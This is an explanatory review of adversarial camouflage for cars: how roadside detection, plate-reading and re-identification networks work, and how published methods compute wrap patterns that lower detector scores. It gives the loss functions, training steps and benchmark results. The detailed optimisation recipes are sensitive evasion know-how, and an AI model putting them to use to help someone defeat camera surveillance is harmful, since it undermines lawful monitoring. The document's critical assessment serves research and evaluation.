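# Adversarial camouflage and physical concealment against vehicle detection and re-identification

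## How camera networks recognise a car, and what it would take to stop them

Adversarial camouflage is a surface pattern computed to make a computer-vision model fail on the object that carries it. On a car, it is a printed wrap or a paint scheme, often a garish one. The models it targets here are those behind roadside cameras, which find vehicles in a picture, read their plates and link pictures of the same vehicle from different places. *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2022) surveys attacks on vision systems that recognise anything from faces to traffic signs, and the earliest attack on vehicle detection it lists dates from 2019.

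The idea reached the general press in August 2026. At Def Con, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, the security researcher Bill Swearingen drove a wrapped 2009 Toyota Yaris past a Flock licence plate camera. *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota And Flock's Cameras Couldn't Tell* (Carscoops, 2026) reports that the camera recorded the car but apparently failed to classify it as one, and notes that this is still a single test. A network has many cameras and several separate ways of telling cars apart, so the effect of one missed classification depends on what the rest of the system does with the picture.

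### From the roadside to the database

*Edge Assisted Multi-Camera Vehicle Tracking Framework for Real-Time and Scalable Deployment*, by Lin, Lockyer and colleagues (2025), describes a complete system in enough detail to follow one car through it. It is a research system that they are also testing in several European cities. Commercial networks will have different settings and some different parts.

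A small computer beside the camera first checks for motion by comparing each frame with a running model of the background and counting the pixels that differ. If more than one in ten thousand pixels differ (about 830 in a 4K frame), the computer starts the detector. This step doesn't depend on what a car looks like, so a patterned car should start the detector as readily as a plain one.

The detector is the model that draws boxes around objects and gives each box a class, such as car or truck, and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Lin and colleagues use a small member of the YOLO family, a line of fast detectors that dominates this kind of work, and discard every box that scores under 0.35. In their early trials, off-the-shelf YOLO models often missed vehicles that were small, far away or seen from overhead, so the team had to retrain them on footage of a roundabout. Because detectors also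 miss some ordinary cars, a test of camouflage has to compare the painted car with an unpainted one in the same position.

Next a tracker joins the boxes from successive frames into a tracklet, meaning one vehicle's path through one camera's view. It goes by position alone. Once three seconds pass with no new box, the computer treats the tracklet as finished, picks up to 25 of its frames and runs each cropped picture of the hatchback through a second model. That model turns the picture into an embedding, here a list of 2,048 numbers, and its training teaches it to give similar lists to pictures of the same vehicle. The computer then averages the lists:

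$$\hat e=\frac{\sum_k c_k e_k}{\left\lVert \sum_k c_k e_k\right\rVert}$$

Here $e_k$ is the embedding from frame $k$ and $c_k$ is the detector's confidence in that frame. For a camouflaged car, this weighting most favours the frames in which the pattern worked least well.

The tracklet, its position and the embeddings then travel to a central server. The pictures stay behind, which cuts the network traffic about 42-fold. The server has to decide whether a car that left one camera's view is the car that entered the next one's a little later, and for each candidate pair it computes a cost:

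$$\text{cost}=(1-\text{similarity})-p(\Delta t)$$

The similarity compares the two embeddings and equals 1 when they point the same way. The server learns $p(\Delta t)$ from earlier traffic, and the term is larger when the travel time between the two cameras is a common one. The server accepts the pairs with the lowest cost first and rejects any pair whose cost is above 0.4. With Lin and colleagues' published settings, $p$ cannot rise above about 0.08 (the peak of a Gaussian curve with a bandwidth of 5), so matching at this stage depends mostly on appearance. Two sightings with a similarity under 0.52 stay separate however well the times fit. Place and time matter more in the earlier step, when the server discards pairs in which a car used the wrong exit or entrance.

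The result goes into a database as one vehicle's route, and it is often wrong even when no vehicle is camouflaged. On a scale where 100 means every vehicle keeps its correct identity throughout, the system scored about 72 on uncamouflaged vehicles filmed by four cameras around a roundabout, and 55 on a harder six-camera set from a US city, also without camouflage.

Plate reading is separate from detecting the car. *BLPR* (2026) divides plate readers into those that work in stages (find the plate, straighten it, recognise the characters, tidy up the result) and single models that go from raw image to text. Neither design has to find the car first. *PatrolVision* (2025) describes two main kinds of plate detector, one of which locates the plate directly in the input image. With that kind, a pattern on the bodywork could stop the system from detecting the car without stopping it from reading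 the plate.

The *National ANPR Standards for Policing and Law Enforcement* (2026) set out how well British police systems must read plates. ANPR is the British term for automatic licence plate recognition (ALPR), the cameras and software that photograph passing vehicles and read their plates. A fixed camera must capture 98% of compliant plates visible to the human eye from the same viewpoint and read 95% of those correctly, or about 93% overall. Each read includes the plate number, time, location and camera. Police cameras add a small picture of the plate and, optionally, a wider one that shows the make, model and colour. If a camera can photograph vehicles on which it found no plate, the system files those as "not read". The data protection impact assessment for Britain's *National ANPR Service* confirms that the database stores a record for all passing vehicles, including those that nobody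 was looking for at the time.

According to the College of Policing, British investigators can search those records by part of a plate or by make, model, colour or tax class. Tax class isn't visible in a photograph, so some of these details presumably come from registration records linked to the plate, and a new wrap would not change them. Other details come from the image itself. *Flock Cameras Can Surveil Cars Without License Plates* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a company presentation in which Flock offers police a "Vehicle Fingerprint" of decals, bumper stickers and roof racks for cases where they lack the full plate.

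An investigator who has a photograph of a car but no plate number can also search by appearance alone, which is called re-identification, or re-ID. The software takes one image, the query, and ranks the images in a stored collection, the gallery, by how close their embeddings are to the query's. *Generalization Limits in Vehicle Re-Identification* (Ben Mabrouk, Tadros and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two re-ID tasks. Matching one front view to another requires attention to details such as stickers, scratches and logos. A front view and a rear view share few such details, so a model has to match them mainly by colour and general shape. A full-body pattern plainly interferes with colour, but it also adds a large, distinctive detail that could help a model match images taken from the same view.

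### Adversarial examples and how to score them

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong. Wei and colleagues distinguish digital attacks, which change the pixels after the camera has formed the image, from physical attacks, which mostly change the object beforehand. Physical attacks are harder because distance, angle, lighting and the camera's processing distort the pattern before the model receives it.

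The attacker's knowledge of the model matters as much. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's internals and can calculate how each change to the pattern would move the score. In a black-box attack, the attacker has at most the model's outputs, and a driver passing a roadside camera normally cannot see even those. Without the internals, attackers commonly compute the pattern on a surrogate model that they can inspect and hope that it transfers to the real target.

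A successful attack can lower the detector's confidence in a car below the 0.35 threshold. In an invented example, the detector boxes a plain hatchback with a confidence of 0.88. When the same car is covered in a computed pattern, in the same spot and light, the confidence falls to 0.31. The detector still produces a box in the right place, but the software discards it. Without a box, there is nothing to crop for an embedding and nothing for the tracker to extend. No tracklet goes to the server, and the appearance database has no record of the car passing. If the threshold had been 0.30, the software would have kept the box and processed it as usual.

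That is one frame, and a car usually stays in view for many. At 15 frames a second, four seconds of driving gives 60 chances to detect it. If the pattern makes the detector miss the car in 90% of frames, and frames are independent, the chance of it missing the car in all 60 is $0.9^{60}$, or about 0.2%. At 99% of frames the chance is still only 55%. The real chance of escaping detection is higher, because neighbouring frames look alike, so misses come in runs, and a tracker may ignore a box that appears only once. Even so, a pattern that works in 90% of frames is much less effective against video than that figure suggests, and less effective than it would be against a camera that takes a single still.

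Researchers report such results in several ways that are easy to confuse. The miss rate is the share of real vehicles that the detector fails to report. The attack success rate is the share of images in which the attack has its intended effect, but researchers differ in which images they count. Suppose a detector finds the plain car in 90 of 100 images, and the painted car in 45 of those 90 and none of the other ten. The miss rate for the painted car is 55%. The attack success rate over all 100 images is also 55%, but that includes the ten images in which the detector missed the plain car too. Over only the 90 images in which it found the plain car, the attack success rate is 50%.

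Average precision does not depend on a single confidence threshold. The tester ranks all the detector's boxes from most to least confident and works down the list. At each point, precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of real vehicles found so far. Average precision summarises precision across all levels of recall. In AP50, a box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least 0.5, where overlap (intersection over union) is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Lin and colleagues report a stricter version, averaged over overlap requirements from 0.5 to 0.95, and their detector scores between 51 and 67 on the four roundabout cameras.

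AP50 can fall even when every car is still detected. If a pattern lowers the confidence scores of correct boxes from 0.9 to 0.4, some false boxes may rank above them, which reduces AP50. But the correct boxes still clear a threshold of 0.35, so every car stays in the record.

Re-ID has its own measures. Rank-1 is the share of queries for which the top result shows the right vehicle. Mean average precision (mAP) takes account of all the correct results. For one query it is

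$$AP=\frac{1}{M}\sum_i P_i\,rel_i$$

where $M$ is the number of correct images in the gallery, $P_i$ is the share of correct images among the first $i$ results, and $rel_i$ is 1 if result $i$ is correct and 0 if not. The mean over all queries is the mAP. (Detection papers also use the name mAP, for an average over object classes.) If the gallery holds two other pictures of the hatchback and the search ranks them first and fourth, the average precision is $(1/1+2/4)/2=0.75$. Push the second picture down to tenth place and it drops to 0.6, while rank-1 does not move at all. An attack can therefore spoil much of a search and leave rank-1 looking healthy.

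Current models do well on the types of vehicle they were trained on, but much worse on others. The three that Ben Mabrouk and colleagues tested reach a mAP of 80 to 84% on VeRi-776, a standard set of traffic-camera images. When the team left hatchbacks, buses, trucks and pick-ups out of the training data, average precision was around 91% for the types the models had trained on and 57 to 60% for the rest. A patterned car may therefore match poorly partly because of its type, which is another reason to test the same vehicle without its pattern.

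### Four different failures

When someone reports that a car "beat" a camera, any of four things may have happened.

If a camera doesn't detect the car, as in the worked example, an appearance search won't find the car in that camera's footage, but a plate reader that detects plates directly can still log the number.

The detector may also have drawn a box around the car but given it the wrong class. If it labels a hatchback as a truck, the system still keeps most of the record, including the time, place, embedding and perhaps the plate, and the wrong label hides the car only from searches filtered by vehicle type. If it labels the car as a kite and the software keeps only vehicles, the effect is the same as no detection. Press accounts of the Def Con test leave some doubt about which of these occurred. Carscoops describes a failure to classify the car, while Bitdefender, a security company,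 reports that the detection software logged nothing.

Detection can also succeed while matching fails. Each camera then records the hatchback correctly, but the network lists it as several vehicles. Anyone who has the plate number from each sighting can link the records again.

The last possibility is that the network matches the hatchback to a stranger's car and adds the hatchback's movements to that car's history. In face recognition research, Wei and colleagues call an attack dodging if the attacker wants any identity except the true one, and impersonation if the attacker wants a particular person's. A driver who only wants to avoid recognition is dodging, but the network may still match the car to another real one.

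The car stays visible in the picture in all of these cases. Bitdefender notes that a person watching video of Swearingen's wrap would still see a car. Someone who knows what to look for might well find a car in a loud pattern sooner than a grey one. In practice, a person can look for the car later only if someone kept the footage. The server in Lin and colleagues' design receives no images, whereas British police systems must forward every image they record to the national databases.

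### What the full claim needs

The claim at issue is that a patterned car can pass through a camera network unrecognised, leaving no usable record of where it went. This is much harder than getting past one camera. In *Large-Scale Vehicle Re-Identification in Urban Surveillance Videos*, Liu, Liu and colleagues built the first version of the VeRi dataset from one hour of video from 20 cameras in a square kilometre, and each vehicle appears on between 2 and 18 of them. A car with a 90% chance of escaping each camera has about a 15% chance of escaping all 18, if the chances are independent. They also concluded that searching by appearance quickly finds similar vehicles, but that an exact match needs the plate.

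The claim is true only if all of the following conditions are met. If one isn't, a narrower claim may still be true, such as that a particular detector missed a particular car.

1. Someone can compute a pattern that hides a simulated car from a detector whose internals they know, at the angles and distances from which cameras view it.
2. The pattern also works on detectors it was not made for, since a driver seldom knows which model a roadside camera runs.
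3. It still works on a real car, after printing, on curved panels and in changing light.
4. People do not pick the car out by eye, which means that the pattern has to look fairly ordinary.
5. Where a detector does find the car, re-ID fails to link the sightings, and fails more often than it would after a plain wrap or a repaint. Otherwise the computation has gained the driver nothing.
6. All this holds against cameras in use, with their own thresholds, their several looks at each car and their plate readers.
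7. It goes on holding once operators know about the pattern and can lower a threshold, retrain a detector or simply search for the car with the strange paint.

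## How a pattern that hides a car from a detector is computed

The first of those seven conditions, success in simulation against a known detector, ought to be the easiest to meet, because the attacker controls the car, the street, the weather and the detector. Researchers still took several years to meet it, mainly because the simulators that draw the most realistic cars don't compute how a change of paint would change the picture. By 2026 the best published pattern cut the target detector's AP50 on a simulated car from 53% to 2%.

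### What the attacker minimises

The attacker starts with a 3D model of a car and a texture, the flat image that wraps around the model to colour its surface (also called a UV map). In CARLA, the open-source driving simulator that most of this research uses, the texture is 2,048 pixels wide and 2,048 high. The task is to choose the colours of those pixels so that the detector's score for the car is as low as possible in all the conditions in which a camera might view it:

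$$T^*=\arg\min_T\ \mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[L_{\text{det}}(D(I(T,c)))\big]+\lambda_1L_{\text{smooth}}(T)+\lambda_2L_{\text{print}}(T)$$

Here $T$ is the texture and $c$ is one combination of camera angle, camera distance, lighting and background. $I(T,c)$ is the picture of the painted car in those conditions, $D$ is the detector, and $L_{\text{det}}$ measures how confidently $D$ detects the car. The other two terms penalise rough patterns and unprintable colours, and the $\lambda$s set their weights. The terms vary between methods, but nearly all methods use this general form.

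The $\mathbb{E}$ stands for expectation, the average over all the conditions in the set $C$. A pattern that fits a single picture tends to fail when the camera moves slightly, so the attacker looks for one that works on average over many viewpoints, distances, lighting conditions and backgrounds. This technique, called expectation over transformation (EoT), began in attacks on image classifiers. The attacker can't compute the full average, so they collect thousands of pictures and process them in small batches.

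For the detection term, Suryanto, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *ACTIVE*, take every box that overlaps the true one by more than 0.5. For each box they multiply two of the detector's outputs: its confidence in the class, and its objectness score, which estimates whether the box contains any object at all. If $s$ is the highest product, the loss is

$$L_{\text{det}}=-\log(1-s)$$

For the hatchback in the earlier example, reducing $s$ from 0.88 to 0.31 lowers the loss from 2.12 to 0.37. The slope of the loss is $1/(1-s)$, about six times as large at 0.88 as at 0.31. The views in which the detector still finds the car therefore have the most influence on the next change to the pattern.

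If the loss contains only the score for "car", the resulting pattern may make the detector report a truck instead, and a camera network would still keep most of that record. ACTIVE therefore uses a loss that lowers the highest score over all classes, which Suryanto and colleagues call a stealth loss. Several other methods lower only the score for "car". The usual measure, AP50 for the car class, counts a car labeled as a truck as a miss, just like a car that isn't detected at all. The AP50 figures in this literature may therefore overstate how often a car would go unrecorded.

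The smoothness term adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$L_{\text{smooth}}=\sum_{u,v}\Big[(q_{u+1,v}-q_{u,v})^2+(q_{u,v+1}-q_{u,v})^2\Big]$$

Here $q_{u,v}$ is the pixel in row $u$ and column $v$. Without this term, the computation tends to produce something like coloured static, which looks unnatural and blurs together at a distance. For the colour term, Lou, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *3D Gaussian Splatting Driven Multi-View Robust Physical Adversarial Camouflage Generation*, use a non-printability score:

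$$L_{\text{print}}=\sum_{\hat p}\prod_{p\in P}|\hat p-p|$$

$P$ is the list of colours that a printer can produce, and $\hat p$ stands for each colour in the picture in turn. The penalty for a colour is a product, and if the colour matches any entry on the list, one factor is zero, so the penalty is zero. A colour far from every entry gets a large penalty.

### One training iteration

The method in Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *FCA*, is the easiest to follow. FCA stands for full-coverage camouflage attack, and the target detector is YOLOv3, an older member of the YOLO family. Wang and colleagues had 12,500 CARLA pictures of an ordinary car, with a record of the camera's position in each. They filled the texture with random noise and then repeated these steps:

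1. The program picks a small batch of the pictures. A segmentation network marks which pixels belong to the car, which gives a mask $m$ that is 1 on the car and 0 elsewhere.
2. A renderer draws the 3D car with the current texture, from the same camera position as in each picture. Call the drawing $O$.
3. The program pastes the drawing over the original car: $I_{\text{adv}}=m\cdot O+(1-m)\cdot I$.
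4. YOLOv3 processes the result and returns boxes, objectness scores and class probabilities.
5. The program computes the loss. In FCA this adds the overlap between the predicted and true boxes, the objectness score, the probability of "car" and the smoothness term.
6. The program works backwards from the loss, through the detector and the renderer, to find how much each texture pixel contributed. It then shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

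In its simplest form the last step is

$$T\leftarrow T-\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial T},\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial T}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial I_{\text{adv}}}\cdot m\cdot\frac{\partial O}{\partial T}$$

with a further contribution from the smoothness term. The step size is $\eta$. The first factor describes how the detector's output depends on the picture, and the attacker can compute it only in a white-box attack. The last factor describes how the drawing depends on the texture. FCA goes through the whole set of pictures five times, and the detector's own weights never change. Ordinary training adjusts the weights so that the detector makes fewer mistakes on fixed pictures. Here the weights stay fixed, and the paint changes until the detector makes more.

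Each spot of paint has to work from many camera angles. A pixel on the bonnet may appear in three pictures of a batch, and making it redder may lower the loss in one and raise it in the other two. The update adds the gradients from all three pictures, so they partly cancel. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Reweighted Adversarial Camouflage for Physical Object Detection Evasion*, identified such conflicts between angles and reweighted the gradients to reduce them.

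### Simulators that give no gradients

The second step is the difficult one. CARLA runs on Unreal Engine 4, a video game engine that draws shadows, reflections and fog convincingly. But the engine outputs only a finished picture and does not compute $\partial O/\partial T$, so step 6 cannot run. The attacker could estimate the gradient by changing one colour value in the texture at a time and redrawing the car. However, a full-size texture holds about 12.6 million colour values, so a single update would take about that many drawings for every camera position.

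*CAMOU* (Zhang et al., 2019) instead trains a clone network, a neural network that imitates the simulator and the detector together. Given a camouflage pattern, the clone predicts how strongly the detector will respond to the painted vehicle. Unlike the simulator, the clone has gradients. The method alternates between training the clone on outputs from the simulator and detector and searching for the pattern with the lowest predicted score.

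How well a pattern made this way works depends on how closely the clone imitates the detector. In *Physical Adversarial Attack on Vehicle Detector in the Carla Simulator*, Wu, Ning and colleagues (2020) tried to reproduce Zhang and colleagues' method but could not get it to work. Their clone imitated the detector only within a small range of colours, and after a few updates its gradients were no longer meaningful, so they were then attacking the clone and not the detector. Zhang and colleagues had released neither code nor implementation details, so the failure may be due to errors in the reimplementation.

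Wu and colleagues then worked without gradients, so they had to make the problem much smaller. In their best configuration, the pattern is a grid of 16 by 16 colours. They enlarge each colour to a square of 32 by 32 pixels and repeat the grid four times in each direction to fill the texture. This leaves 768 numbers to choose instead of 12.6 million. Because the grid repeats, at least part of the same pattern should also be visible from any side of the car.

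The search starts from 100 random mosaics. The program keeps the best, makes 20 small random changes to each starting point, and moves in whichever direction lowered the detector's score. The published settings require at least 1,500 mosaics, each viewed from 16 camera positions, or at least 24,000 pictures. The target was Light-Head R-CNN, a detector that first proposes regions of the picture and then classifies them. It found a black car in 91% of test pictures, a car with a random mosaic in 57%, and the car with the best mosaic in 39%. About two thirds of the drop therefore came from painting the car in bright squares, and one third from the search.

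A later retest makes both methods look even weaker. On YOLOv3 in CARLA, Suryanto and colleagues measured an AP50 of 91% for a normal car, 60% for a simple, unoptimised camouflage pattern, 59% for the CAMOU pattern and 58% for the searched mosaic. Methods that use true gradients have since replaced both.

### Neural renderers

A differentiable renderer draws a 3D scene and can also compute how each texture pixel affects the resulting image. The first one attackers adopted, the Neural 3D Mesh Renderer, approximates the gradient for the step that turns surfaces into pixels. This let them backpropagate the loss to the car's texture.

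*Dual Attention Suppression Attack* (DAS, 2021) was an early use of such a renderer on cars. The method finds the regions of the picture that most influence the model's output, and changes the pattern until those regions lie away from the car. The idea is that different models rely on similar regions, so a pattern that moves them should work on several models. The pattern also keeps the shape of a chosen "seed" picture so that people find it less suspicious, and it covers only the roof, bonnet and doors.

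FCA repaired two weaknesses in DAS. Its pattern covers the entire body except the glass, tyres and lights, and its loss directly lowers the detector's outputs instead of working through a map of influential regions. Wang and colleagues tested both patterns in CARLA pictures on YOLOv5, a later relative of the detector they used to compute the FCA pattern. YOLOv5 found the car correctly in 92% of pictures when the car was plain, 73% with DAS and 32% with FCA.

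### Why attackers cover the whole car

A pattern that covers the whole car is visible from more directions than a patch on one panel. A flat patch on a door is out of sight from half of all directions, and from most of the rest it is at a slant to the camera. At 60 degrees from straight on, it appears half as wide. A patch on the bonnet is almost edge-on to a low camera. A driver who passes many cameras cannot choose which side of the car each one faces, and other traffic may hide the patched panel.

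Wang and colleagues tested this by extending DAS to the whole body without changing its loss. This lowered the share of pictures with a correct detection by a further 11 to 19 percentage points across four detectors. FCA, which has the same coverage as the extended DAS but uses a different loss and pastes the car into the scene differently, lowered the share by another 17 to 28 points. So coverage helped, but in this comparison the rest of the method mattered more. *Learning Coated Adversarial Camouflages for Object Detectors* (2021) reports a similar advantage for coverage. Its coating, computed in 3D, misled detectors from any viewpoint and did so better than separate patches pieced together.

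A pattern painted all around a car still works better from some directions than from others. Wang and colleagues divided the directions around the car into eight sectors and measured an attack success rate, the share of cars that YOLOv5 found before painting and then missed or mislabelled afterwards. At a camera distance of 10 in the renderer's units, the rate ranged from 69% to 92% between sectors. When they also hid part of the car, the rate was 92% or more at distances up to 3, but only 62% to 79% at distances of 5 and 10. Unpainted parts probably account for some of this variation. A plate camera views a car from the front or rear, where glass, lights and the plate take up much of the picture, so the pattern presumably works less well there.

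### Light, shadow and curved panels

Early neural renderers drew the car separately from the street and lit it with their own light source, so it had no proper shadows or reflections, and even its windscreen was opaque. Suryanto and colleagues tested how much this mattered by putting the finished DAS and FCA textures on an Audi E-Tron in Unreal Engine. YOLOv3's AP50 on the FCA car was 52% in FCA's own renderings and 92% in Unreal Engine, so much of FCA's apparent success had depended on its renderer. For DAS, AP50 rose from 89% to 96%, compared with almost 100% for a normal car. Reflected light in Unreal Engine hid most of both patterns.

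The same group had already proposed a remedy in *DTA* (Suryanto, Kim and colleagues, 2022), which lets the game engine draw the car and trains a network to predict how the scene changes the look of the paint. Each training example is a pair of pictures that differ only in the flat colour of the car. From the first picture, the network produces four colour maps, which roughly describe where the scene darkens, brightens or tints the surface. Simple additions, subtractions and multiplications apply these maps to the car's colour in the second picture, and training continues until the result matches that picture. The second colour never passes through the main part of the network, so the network cannot just memorise the colours it trained on. All the operations have gradients, so the attacker can still run step 6 while keeping most of the engine's realism.

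DTA computes a small square pattern, repeats it across a flat sheet, and tilts the sheet to match the camera's position. In the 2023 retest, it lowered YOLOv3's AP50 in CARLA to 33%, compared with 77% for FCA. Its weakness is that the sheet is flat while a car's panels are curved, so the pattern sits differently in training than on the finished car. For the Audi, AP50 was 17% in DTA's own images and 42% in the engine.

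ACTIVE replaced the sheet with triplanar mapping, which projects the pattern onto the car from three perpendicular directions and blends the projections according to the angle of the surface at each point. A door therefore takes its colour mostly from the side and a roof mostly from above. The method gets the shape of the surface from a depth image and doesn't need a texture map made for one model of car, so Suryanto and colleagues could compute a single pattern on five cars at once. During training, they also randomly changed the scale, position, brightness and contrast of the finished pictures.

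On the Audi, AP50 was 1% in ACTIVE's own pictures and 7% in the engine, so the pattern lost far less of its effect. In the wider test on YOLOv3 in CARLA, AP50 fell from 91% for normal cars to 20%. On five other cars not used to compute the pattern, it fell from 86% to 23%, which is good evidence that one pattern can work on many cars.

The team also removed parts of the method one at a time. Averaged over five choices of loss, AP50 was 59% without triplanar mapping and the random changes, and 24% with both. The choice of loss mattered less than the accuracy of the drawing. The stealth loss alone gave 22%, adding smoothness gave 20%, and adding a term that pulls the paint towards the background's colours raised it to 28%.

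Zhou, Lyu and colleagues (2024) found in *RAUCA* that repeated patterns, such as those of DTA and ACTIVE, were still placed slightly differently on the car in training and in testing. Methods that paint a UV map, such as FCA, put every pixel in the right place but ignored light and weather. RAUCA combines the strengths of both. The Neural 3D Mesh Renderer places the texture, and a second network extracts the scene's lighting from an engine-rendered picture of a white car and applies it to the renderer's output. The training pictures cover 16 weather conditions, which combine four sun heights with four fog densities.

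Over those 16 conditions in CARLA, YOLOv3's AP50 was 70% for a normal car, 44% for ACTIVE and 30% for RAUCA. In 16 conditions that were absent from training, the figures were 81%, 59% and 37%. Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the choice of renderer changes the effect of adding varied weather to the training pictures. With the old renderer, the added weather made the pattern slightly less effective (AP50 rose from 60% to 64%), because that renderer could put fog behind the car but not on it, which made the pictures less realistic. With the new renderer, the added weather made the pattern more effective (AP50 fell from 42% to 30%).

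Smoothing the pattern did little to weaken the attack. In FCA, dropping the smoothness term raised the attack success rate by about one percentage point or less on three of four detectors, and by 1.4 points on the other. In RAUCA, a small smoothness weight improved the attack, lowering AP50 from 34% to 30%.

RAUCA-E2E, a 2025 successor to RAUCA, optimises the UV map end to end to reduce errors when sampling it. *Flexible Physical Camouflage Generation Based on a Differential Approach* varies lighting, material and viewpoint inside the renderer, and uses a diffusion model to make the texture. The larger change, however, has been to rebuild the car and its surroundings from photographs.

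### Rebuilding the scene from photographs

The methods so far need a ready-made 3D model of the car and a simulator's version of the street, and neither quite matches the real thing. Lou and colleagues removed that need in 2025 with a method they call PGA. It uses 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a large cloud of soft-edged ellipsoids. Each ellipsoid has a position $\mu$, a shape and orientation $\Sigma$, an opacity and a colour, and its density at a point $x$ is

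$$g(x)=\exp\!\left(-\tfrac12(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)\right)$$

The software draws a picture by flattening the ellipsoids onto the image and blending them. It adjusts the ellipsoids until the pictures match a set of photographs. Lou and colleagues used 282 frames from a drone video for a real Volkswagen Golf Sportsvan. Every step has gradients, so the attack can use the same software as its renderer. The attack changes only the ellipsoids' colours, because changing their shapes would mean rebuilding the car's bodywork.

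Some ellipsoids lie under the car's surface and show through from certain angles, so Lou and colleagues pulled the ellipsoids towards the surface. An ellipsoid's colour can also depend on the direction of view. This is useful for reproducing reflections, but it lets the computation give one spot of paint different colours for different cameras, which ordinary paint cannot do. The researchers therefore allowed the attack to change only the part of the colour that is the same from every side.

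They also made the training harder on purpose. Before each update, the program adds faint noise $\sigma$ to the background, chosen to help the detector find the car, and only then improves the pattern:

$$\min_{G}\ \max_{\lVert\sigma\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\ L\big(I(G,c)+\sigma\cdot(1-m)\big)$$

$G$ is the set of ellipsoids and $\epsilon$ limits the strength of the noise. The program stops adding noise as soon as the detector finds the car, because too much would leave the pattern no chance. A pattern that survives this should depend less on what happens to be behind the car. (The update rule in the published paper has a plus sign, which would raise the loss. Since the stated aim is to lower it, this looks like a misprint.)

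On Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector that proposes regions before classifying them, the average AP50 in CARLA was 82% for a normal car, 34% with RAUCA camouflage and 7% with PGA camouflage. These averages cover distances of 5 to 20 metres in sun and under cloud. In most of these tests, Lou and colleagues painted only part of the body, to limit the cost of a real version. A strong method can therefore work without covering the whole car, at least against the detector it targets, although the painted area was still far larger than a single patch.

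PGA is weaker at shallow camera angles than its average suggests, which matters for roadside cameras. AP50 was below 5% when the camera pointed down at 30 degrees or more, but 21% at 20 degrees, the shallowest angle tested. A camera on a six-metre pole looking at a car 20 metres away points down at about 17 degrees.

*R-PGA* (Lou, Liang and colleagues, 2026), the successor to PGA, fixes a flaw in how PGA handles light. Ordinary Gaussian splatting records a surface as it looked when photographed, so sunlight and shadow become part of its colour. The attack could then alter the recorded light as if it were paint, and the program could not show the car at another time of day. R-PGA stores the surface's own colour (its albedo) separately from its roughness, metallic sheen and the light that falls on it. The attack changes only the albedo, and the program can redraw the car under new lighting.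 A separate image model produces a background to match.

R-PGA also departs from the plain average in expectation over transformation. Lou and colleagues found that earlier patterns failed at much the same angles, whatever the pattern, partly because of the car's shape and its unpainted areas. An average can be low even if the pattern fails completely at a few such angles. R-PGA therefore keeps a difficulty score $s_i$ for each combination of viewing conditions, based on how well the detector has done there recently, and draws the difficult combinations more often:

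$$P(c_i)=\frac{\exp(s_i/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(s_j/\tau)}$$

According to Lou and colleagues' proof, this sampling amounts to minimising $\tau\log\sum_i\exp(L_i/\tau)$, which is never smaller than the worst single loss. The match is only approximate in practice, because the stored scores are running averages rather than the current losses. The sampling may also favour difficult views only mildly, because Lou and colleagues set $\tau$ to 1. If each score is a single confidence between 0 and 1, the program draws the hardest conditions at most 2.7 times as often as the easiest, once the starting values have little effect on the averages.

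The sampling helped nonetheless. R-PGA brought YOLOv3's AP50 in CARLA down to 2.3%, against 6.5% for a version without it.

### Comparing the methods

Three groups have retested older patterns alongside their own on YOLOv3 in CARLA. The table gives the detector's AP50 in per cent, so a lower figure means a more effective pattern.

| Pattern | ACTIVE test, 2023 | RAUCA test, 2024 | R-PGA test, 2026 |
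|---|---|---|---|
| None (normal car) | 90.7 | 70.0 | 52.5 |
| Random pattern | 70.0 | 62.3 | – |
| CAMOU | 59.2 | – | – |
| Wu and colleagues | 58.0 | – | – |
| DAS | 88.5 | 63.8 | – |
| FCA | 76.9 | 55.5 | 49.8 |
| DTA | 33.3 | 50.7 | 34.6 |
| ACTIVE | 19.5 | 43.9 | 19.3 |
| RAUCA | – | 30.4 | 18.7 |
| GRAC (Liang and colleagues) | – | – | 15.2 |
| RAUCA-E2E | – | – | 11.2 |
| PGA | – | – | 3.2 |
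| R-PGA | – | – | 2.3 |

Figures from different columns are not comparable because the tests differ in weather, angles and distances. The normal car scores only 52.5% in the 2026 test partly because that test includes views from directly overhead, where these detectors do badly anyway. In each column, the group that ran the test also developed the method with the best result. RAUCA beat ACTIVE by 13.5 points in the RAUCA paper's test, but by less than one point in Lou and colleagues' test.

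The methods rank in broadly the same order in all three tests, though, and the gap between the 2021 methods and the latest ones is too large for the choice of test to explain. DAS did worse than a random pattern in both tests that included one, and FCA did worse in one of them. Claims based on those early papers are out of date, because their patterns were weaker than reported and today's are much stronger.

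AP50 also depends on the ranking of false boxes and on the label, so the 2.3% does not mean that YOLOv3 missed the car in 97.7% of pictures. Lou and colleagues tested each pattern on 4,320 separate still pictures, spread evenly over angles from ground level to directly above. A car driving past a roadside camera stays within a narrow band of those angles for several seconds. None of these tests measures the share of complete passes in which the detector never reports the car, which is the figure needed to judge whether it escapes detection.

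## Whether a pattern works on detectors it was not made for

The lowest scores in those tests come from white-box attacks, which a driver cannot mount against a roadside camera. The driver also cannot repaint the car between one operator's cameras and the next. A wrap stays on the car for years, during which an operator can install a new detector overnight. One pattern therefore has to work on many detectors, perhaps including some that did not exist when the attacker computed it.

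Transfer is the success of a pattern on a model, vehicle or setting that played no part in computing it. If $T_s$ is a pattern computed on the surrogate $s$, its effect on a target detector $t$ is

$$\Delta_{s\to t}=\text{AP50}_t(\text{plain car})-\text{AP50}_t(\text{car with }T_s)$$

When $s$ and $t$ are the same detector, this is the white-box effect. Detectors also do worse on cars in random paint, so a stricter comparison uses a randomly painted car instead of a plain one as the baseline. Only the remaining drop is due to how the pattern was computed.

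The target may be a later model in the surrogate's family, as when a pattern made with YOLOv3 is tested on YOLOv5. It may have a different architecture. One-stage detectors such as YOLO predict all boxes in a single pass, two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions, and transformer detectors relate every part of the picture to every other part. The target may also share the surrogate's architecture but have different training images. The pattern may be applied to a different vehicle, or tested on a model with a different task, such as segmentation, which labels every pixel instead of drawing boxes. A change of vehicle matters mainly to someone who wants to sell one wrap for many cars, and the driver can't control the other changes.

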